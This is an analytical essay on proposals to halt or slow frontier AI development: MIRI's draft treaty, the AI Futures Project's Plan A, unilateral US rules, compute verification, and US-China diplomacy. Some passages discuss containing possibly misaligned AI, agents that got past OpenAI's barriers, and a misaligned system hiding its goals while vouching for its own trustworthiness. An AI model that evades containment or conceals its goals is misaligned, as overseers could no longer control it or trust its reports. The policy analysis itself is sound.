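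In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which safety talks the government would not challenge, and they could issue it without waiting for Congress. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, so it would protect companies less than an exemption written into law.

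Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down when a statute requires it are following the law rather than an agreement with each other. They may also lobby for such a statute together. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby jointly, even for rules that would limit competition. Amodei and Altman could therefore lawfully ask Congress to limit how fast companies develop AI, even though a private agreement between them to do so might be illegal.

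## What a coordinated halt would consist of

A law that the companies persuaded Congress to pass would bind only developers in the United States. To stop China's developers too, the two governments would need to agree on limits and be able to check each other's compliance. Two research groups have worked out such limits in detail. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades. The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 would let AI keep improving under joint supervision, with superintelligence arriving in about 2040.

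### MIRI's limits on training

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. The council could act only if all its members agreed. Experts at a new Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training runs and test models. In an emergency its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

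The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
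| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

The upper limit is a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and anyone can download many of these. Downloaded copies can't be recalled, so the agreement would let people keep using these models as they are but restrict how much anyone may improve them.

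### One training run under the agreement

Suppose that a Brazilian company wants to train a Portuguese language model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations. On 100 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, the run would take about twelve days. The company would have to go through these steps:

1. It uses chips in a registered building that inspectors can enter, because 100 chips is above the limit for unregistered clusters.
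2. It gives the technical body all its training code and data, with an estimate of the number of operations. The technical body can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access.
3. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
4. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
5. During the run, the company makes only small changes that the technical body approved beforehand, and it hands over copies of the partly trained model on request. The technical body can halt the run if it sees worrying abilities.
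6. The technical body may test the finished model and use the results to adjust the limits.

A company could train a model with 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations without telling anyone. It would not be allowed to train one with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or to use 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to improve a model it had downloaded.

The two inspectors' vetoes would give the United States and China great power over other countries' AI industries. An American inspector could hold up the Brazilian model to protect an American competitor. The article on training does not require inspectors to decide by a deadline or to explain a refusal. Adding both requirements would make the agreement easier for other countries to accept.

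### Chips and researchers

Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to register it and keep it in a monitored building. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Someone with an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could break the lower limit of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, but would need about two years to break the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

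Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to its registered building. Few factories can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The council could also cap yearly production, which would limit the compute overhang. Countries outside the agreement generally couldn't buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

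The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models within the same limits. The restrictions cover research on more powerful training methods for general AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Governments could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on medical diagnosis, new materials or robots for specific tasks could continue.

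### Inspection, force and withdrawal

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get into the site within 24 hours, and each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. MIRI's draft would be stronger with that rule. Without it, each power would rely heavily on its own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, whom the agreement would protect and offer asylum.

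Enforcement begins with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, and the other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer virus and the 2025 air strikes, but both were aimed at the nuclear programme of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Read literally, the article would let China bomb an American data centre on credible evidence, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China could veto any finding against itself. Force might deter a small country, but between the two leading powers it would risk a nuclear war. The real deterrent for either of them is that its rival would start racing again.

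A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Neither superpower seems likely to comply once it has decided that its vital interests require leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is the AI Futures Project's year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI should develop "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of in a single year.

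Plan A also begins with a halt. *Executive summary* by hardlyworking1 explains that both countries declare their computing power and stop all new training, while their chips keep running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies must publish their algorithms, so none can gain a secret lead, but they keep their models' weights private. If the weights were public, a hidden project could start from a downloaded model, or a terrorist could strip out its safeguards.

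Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies train new models in data centres that both governments can audit, under a ceiling on ability that the two countries raise together. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, add that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check on the others. In the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and very large numbers of AI systems at that level work on alignment.

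Plan A includes safeguards in case those systems are misaligned. Guards search people leaving the data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor for suspicious behaviour, and the outside connection is so slow that copying a model's weights over it would take decades. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. They might not contain systems as capable as the best human experts either, since the weaker agents that attacked Hugging Face got past OpenAI's barriers. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure, and companies would be less rushed, but the barriers would have to work for years.

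According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even under this slowdown only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and the government would pay everyone a dividend from the wealth that AI created.

To discourage either side from breaking the deal, each country would build its new data centres where its rival's army could easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the owner would destroy its chips rather than let the other side capture them. The group proposed this "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy for an overhang. It is one of the plan's weakest parts, because a government might hesitate to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, or find a way to keep using them. Larsen himself thinks that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious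 danger and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable.

### Rules for the United States alone

In August Lifland and colleagues also proposed rules that the US government could adopt without waiting for China. The government would first impose a temporary halt, during which companies would use all their chips to serve customers, and then replace it with one of two rules.

Under one proposal, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. It would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of the code. Regulators would then not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got free.

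The alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only once it is at least nine months old. That wait is at least three times as long as the one in Amodei's proposed speed limit. Customers would have new models well before a company's own researchers could use them to build the next ones.

Eventually the government would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same kind of access as embedded evaluators would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk continuously, the cumulative risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. Lifland and colleagues admit that a 1% monthly limit is enormously high by aviation standards, and chose it as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. They also warn that a government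 could abuse a limit based on assessors' opinions more easily than one based on computing power, for instance to punish a company it disliked.

These rules would be easier to introduce than a treaty, but they could gain only about a year if China carried on. If China adopted similar rules, the United States could tighten its own.

| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A | United States first |
|---|---|---|---|
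| What it limits | Size of training runs, and research towards stronger general AI | Ability of new models | Computing power for AI research, or the age of models used in it; later, estimated risk |
| Who decides | United States and China, unanimously | United States and China together; each regulates its own companies | US government, advised by outside assessors |
| What stays legal | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | New models below the ceiling, and published research | Serving customers, safety research, a little capability research |
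| How development resumes | Both governments amend the agreement | The ceiling rises in steps, with a long pause at top human level | It slows but continues after the first halt |

### When each plan would permit superintelligence

MIRI's draft has no end date, and none of its fifteen articles contains a test for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues separately suggest conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Lifting the ban would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

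Washington and Beijing could legally ignore these conditions, though, and lift the ban early for the economic benefits. The drafters could make that harder by requiring a favourable finding from an independent scientific panel before any vote. The suggested conditions also leave out the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

The requirement for a record of success is hard to meet during a halt, because developers could not train the increasingly capable models that researchers need to test their methods. Researchers could still study existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. If it never did, researchers would have to use much weaker systems to infer how a superintelligence would behave.

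Plan A would produce better evidence, because each rise in the ceiling would give researchers new models to test their predictions on, but each rise could also go wrong. The team that proposed Plan A, quoted by hardlyworking1, favours a complete stop if the treaty is likely to last and stronger models would add little to safety research, and Plan A if the treaty is fragile and stronger models would help. They think that even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Alexander gives the example of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026.

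The halt in Plan A ends in two stages. In about 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems at top human level are aligned, they give those systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. The AI systems then advise on when superintelligence would be safe. In the scenario, work on superintelligence begins soon afterwards, but Alexander writes that people should wait until 2100 if the systems ask for that long.

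This gives AI systems much of the responsibility for a decision that people in a careful world would probably want to make themselves. The same systems would also have done most of the research showing that they could be trusted, so a misaligned system that had hidden its goals might be trusted anyway. Alexander's best case avoids much of this problem because researchers replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI, and people prove that it is aligned or at least accepts correction. A person can sometimes check a proof that only a machine could have found, but nobody knows whether a design that allows such a proof exists.

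The rules for the United States alone have no separate test for superintelligence, so a company could build it if the assessors estimated that its risk was below the monthly limit.

### What inspectors can check today

Inspectors have to find out whether a country has hidden any AI chips, and whether the chips they know about are doing only permitted work. Hidden chips are easy to find in the largest clusters and much harder to find in smaller ones. The table combines MIRI's estimates with the electricity that H100s use.

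| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Power used by the chips | Target for finding them | Best ways for foreigners to detect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Day 1 | Satellites, power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Day 1 | Satellites, power use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
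| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

A cluster of 100,000 chips needs power lines visible in satellite images, while 16 chips use about as much electricity as a fast home charger for an electric car. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

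Large numbers of hidden chips are a much greater danger than small clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government secretly gathered 100,000 of them in one place, it could exceed MIRI's upper limit in an afternoon, though it would still have to hide the building, power supply and staff.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Plan A, the supervised companies keep improving during that time, which makes it harder for a secret project to catch up. Under MIRI's halt they would stop improving, so any secret project that made progress would eventually take the lead. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many team members had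 different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain very uncertain.

Checking how known chips are used is a newer problem. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is located, and how it is divided between training models and running them. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training with today's methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables allow a company to serve customers but not to train models.

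A more flexible system would let inspectors check a company's work without seeing its secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices called network taps, which record the data passing between computers in a data centre. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the company keeps the records and gives the inspectors only a signed digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if the record were changed. The inspectors pick some records at random, and the company has to produce them in a sealed facility. Computers there repeat the work and report only whether it matches what the company declared.

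Random checks can catch large violations without inspecting every record. If forbidden work is hidden in 1% of the records, inspectors who check 500 at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one instance. If it is hidden in only one record in 10,000, the chance drops to 5%. So the method works better for large training runs, which leave many records, than for small experiments.

### What needs more work

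If governments signed an agreement tomorrow, they could immediately use satellites, sales records and inspectors, and switch off any chips they could not check. Lifland and colleagues think a sudden international halt might require each country to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups building devices for monitoring data centres, expects those devices to take another year or two. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with built-in controls that could resist tampering by a government will take two to five years. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it, are further off.

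A shortage of people and practice is a bigger obstacle than money. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a 2026 workshop on verifying AI treaties, the first of its kind, which had only about 40 participants. They mostly agreed on a first version of a verification system, in which a data centre's owner declares its work and inspectors check it with devices added to the building, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

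*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that researching verification now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance. Both efforts could begin before anyone agrees to a halt.

Some activities may remain very hard to check. Harack expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, to face severe political difficulties. Small experiments on better training methods would also be hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. That is a reasonable standard, because in an assurance game a country can keep its side of a pause without being certain that its rival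 is doing the same.

The most serious gap in MIRI's draft has opened since its publication. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. The draft bans such research but lets people keep using existing models, so a government could use thousands of copies to develop better algorithms while declaring that they were serving customers. Inspectors would have to check what the models were doing as well as whether anyone was training them. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that addressing it would require much more invasive controls.

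### Falling compute needs and the policing of research

Better algorithms would gradually undermine MIRI's limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Governments could lower the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

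If MIRI's restrictions on research cut the rate of progress to a quarter, the same change would take about 17 years. The restrictions would help less against a sudden discovery. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Plan A favors openness. When companies have to publish every discovery, they gain less by looking for new ones, and regulators can see what is coming. But hidden projects can read the same publications. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that huge improvements that work with little computing power have been rare, despite a long search. This is some comfort for a halt of a few years, but less for one of several decades, or if AI systems join the search.

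MIRI's proposed restrictions on research raise the stronger objection on grounds of freedom. A lecturer could break the law by teaching a better way to train a model, and the boundary between improving a medical tool and improving general AI is often unclear. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, and that they propose this one only because a halt would fail without it. They point out that since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this secrecy violated free speech.

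Controls on technology don't always last. The United States restricted exports of strong cryptography until 1996, but the software spread around the world anyway. AI algorithms would be just as easy to copy. A ban would probably work better against companies that need investors, staff and thousands of chips than against a few determined people.

### Surveillance

To enforce the research rules, governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could use a list of researchers to harass its critics or accuse a dissident of forbidden work.

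Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is a greater threat to freedom. If a company builds a superintelligence it can control, one to ten people might hold more power than any government has ever had. Scher and colleagues also propose narrow legal powers, openness about how governments use them, and oversight by several countries.

That is a good reason to prefer a halt to an uncontrolled race, but it gives little protection to a researcher in a country without independent courts. The chip rules are much easier to defend because they affect almost no one except owners of expensive equipment. Governments could start with those rules and monitor individual researchers only if better algorithms began to make the chip limits ineffective. The drawback is that some of those algorithms would already have spread by then.

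## Whether the United States and China could agree

MIRI's agreement and Plan A both need China's consent. The rules that would apply only to the United States don't need it, but they can hold development back only while American developers are ahead.

### How much delay the American lead allows

Amodei thinks that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland and colleagues put the lead at four to eight months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines scores from many tests into one scale, then measures how long Chinese developers took to reach each level after an American model did.

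Such estimates usually compare released models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead is three months longer than the release dates suggest, unless its Chinese rival is also holding a model back. Chinese models that learned from American output may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work, which would make the lead look shorter than it is. The gap in hardware is probably much larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

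The table shows how many months an American halt could last before China caught up. The third column assumes that Chinese developers would progress at half their present pace without new American models to copy, so a six-month lead would last a year, as Lifland and colleagues expect. The last column assumes that American developers start again while they still have a three-month lead.

| American lead | China keeps its pace | China slows to half its pace | Half pace, three months' lead kept |
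|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months |

Slowing down gains no more time than stopping. If China keeps its pace, a seven-month lead allows a seven-month halt or fourteen months at half speed, and either one delays every later American milestone by seven months. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for is possible only if the lead is long or Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. The many years that Lifland thinks necessary would require an agreement.

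### The Washington summit

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's first essay. That morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports. Xi did not repeat that position, but said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He proposed no specific limit in those remarks, so they were compatible with almost any pace of development.

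The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

The two governments did not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls their talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When a reporter asked about this, China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the term, replying that it respected the American wording and that countries could keep discussing the matter and look for consensus (赵 (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*).

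The incident channel could be useful. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. In July, OpenAI's alarms took eleven days to reveal what its agents were doing, so Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for most of that time.

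Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline makes accidents less dangerous but does not commit either side to build less. The two governments set theirs up in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

### What followed by December

The White House expected the next exchange under the Dialogue by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' next meeting would advance the Dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

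Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent announced a more definite agreement between the leaders, that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement.

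China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for human control, but it mentions neither the military promise nor the Dialogue. So the leaders discussed AI by the November deadline, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the Dialogue, and neither government has announced a result from one.

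The military promise goes further than the one Xi made with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI rather than how companies build it, so it would not require developers in either country to train fewer models. It would also be very hard to check, because a human who approves every recommendation within seconds is still technically involved.

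Progress may be slow. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that both sides may want to build trust on easier subjects first, such as farm trade. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

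### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials have consistently supported talks. In July a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed about AI (新京报's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026)). In September China called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The word "advancing" suggests that Beijing wants to cooperate on safety while still developing AI rapidly.

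Proposals to slow down are less welcome in China when they come from American companies. China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's September essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (June 2026) had already questioned Anthropic's motives, because the company called for a conditional pause three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. The analysis also noted that Anthropic released two new models within a week of the call.

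Fudan's practical objections matter more for a treaty. Inspectors can find missile silos, but a company could say it had stopped training a model while continuing inside a private data centre. The Pentagon agreed in May to run eight companies' AI on classified networks, which Fudan expects to make American work harder to monitor. China would need assurance that laboratories working with the American military were complying, though Americans usually discuss verification as a way to catch China cheating. Fudan also argues that no pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that develop AI. This is true of AI in general but less true of frontier models, which require huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make.

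Other Chinese scientists are more supportive of limits. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Hinton and other researchers in Shanghai in July 2025 to call for internationally agreed red lines that governments could verify. Chinese leaders can therefore hear the case for restraint from a prominent scientist at home instead of an American competitor, though his support does not commit the government.

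### Three dangers of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) advises Washington not to provoke a race that China may not have joined. It argues that a country that races might be overtaken, might start a war, or might lose control of what it builds. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but superintelligence, unlike a missile, could also take power from the government that owns it.

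Rendall and colleagues argue that war could break out partly because AI's contribution to military power is hard to measure. Spies can count aircraft and missiles, but they can only guess how much a new model adds to a rival's strength. If each side overestimates its own position, both may enter a war expecting to win. AI might also help one country find the other's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, and a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might strike while it still had one. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect the deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear of losing it could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

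Some researchers conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should improve safety both alone and with China. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gives the first conclusion some support, since it is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. But the following month Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal, and a government can adopt a company's goal quickly. American officials might encourage China's government to do so. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, which could give Chinese planners a reason to propose a similar one.

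If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, a deal is easier to reach now than after Beijing has committed itself. If they are wrong, American restraint would shorten the US lead without reassuring anyone. Either way, they give good reasons to try talks early, because the risks of war and lost control fall on both countries, whichever is ahead.

### Threats of sabotage

Rivals might also hold each other back without a formal agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence rather than risk being dominated. On this argument, neither country should try to build one, since each knows the other would respond this way. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured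 AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account, a worried state would start by spying on a rival and then secretly corrupt its training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the rival's data centres or their power stations with computer viruses and, as a last resort, missiles. They think this is already roughly the situation. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would trigger an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

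In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, and it can keep that threat in reserve for decades. A country that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project must recognise that the project is dangerous in time to act before it is finished. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that threats of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, because rivals cannot see each other's progress clearly or be sure that an attack would succeed.

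False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose American companies carry out ten very large training runs a year, and Chinese intelligence has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a bid for superintelligence. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 40% within a year and 79% within three. If China waited for better evidence, it might act too late. Each side would also hide and protect its data centres, which would make them harder to inspect and could make the rival attack sooner.

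The threat of sabotage probably still has some value. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing and more reason to let inspectors confirm that it isn't racing. But the inspections would then do most to prevent a race, and governments could agree to them without first threatening to sabotage each other's power stations.

### Two arms treaties

Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched.

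The treaty was relatively easy to check because it banned the whole class of missile, so finding even one would prove cheating. Each side also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory. Both governments could safely comply because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which shows that unequal rivals can agree if both value the result.

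The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. China had never joined and was free to build the missiles the other two had renounced. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russia's breach, though many American officials were also worried about China's missiles. An AI agreement would need inspections that last as long as its limits, and a way to bring in new competitors.

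The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union had helped write the treaty, yet in the same decade it expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

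President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, but some Soviet officials assumed that he had hidden it. Lifland's plan for the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards could run into the same problem, because an American pause would impress China only if China could verify it.

AI has something in common with both cases. Inspectors can count large clusters of chips much as they counted missiles, while an improved algorithm is closer to a biological weapon, because a small team can develop it in an ordinary-looking building. But AI differs from missiles in several ways. Strict limits would cost AI companies enormous revenue, whereas missiles had no commercial use. One hidden AI project might change the balance of power, which a few hidden missiles would not have done. And China would have to accept staying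 behind the United States for as long as a pause lasted, whereas destroying missiles left both sides with none.

Another difference is how quickly AI changes. The missile treaty took six years to negotiate, starting in 1981, and Fudan is right that AI would pass through several generations in that time. Limits on chips would go out of date more slowly than limits on particular models, but an AI agreement would still need a standing body that could change its rules without a new treaty. The danger of losing control of AI is one difference that could make a deal easier, because it threatens both countries even if neither intends to harm the other.

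### Whether export controls help

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Supporters such as Amodei want stricter controls to lengthen the American lead. The controls also give Washington something to trade. In 1983 NATO began to deploy new missiles in Europe, partly to have something to bargain with. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks, but it returned in 1985 and signed a treaty two years later. Pressure can lead to a deal after making relations worse, though a two-year break in talks would do much more harm in the case of AI.

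Washington would have to be willing to make the trade. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The meeting still produced its modest promise about military AI, so controls evidently don't prevent all cooperation. But China has little reason to accept limits on its developers if it expects the controls to stay whatever it does. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem, and tightening controls just before a summit makes that view harder to change.

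Export controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it may buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own supply. American officials can use Nvidia's records to trace the chips it sells, but they would need Chinese cooperation to count chips made in Chinese factories. Effective controls slow Chinese AI developers now, but they also protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, so verification gets harder the longer the controls last.

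Relaxing the controls as a reward for restraint has the opposite risk, because China could take the chips and then break the agreement. Renting computing power to Chinese companies in data centres abroad would be safer, because inspectors could watch how the companies used it and the data centres' owners could cut off access within hours if China cheated. The November rules also restrict this access, so the United States has for now given up the concession that would be easiest to reverse.
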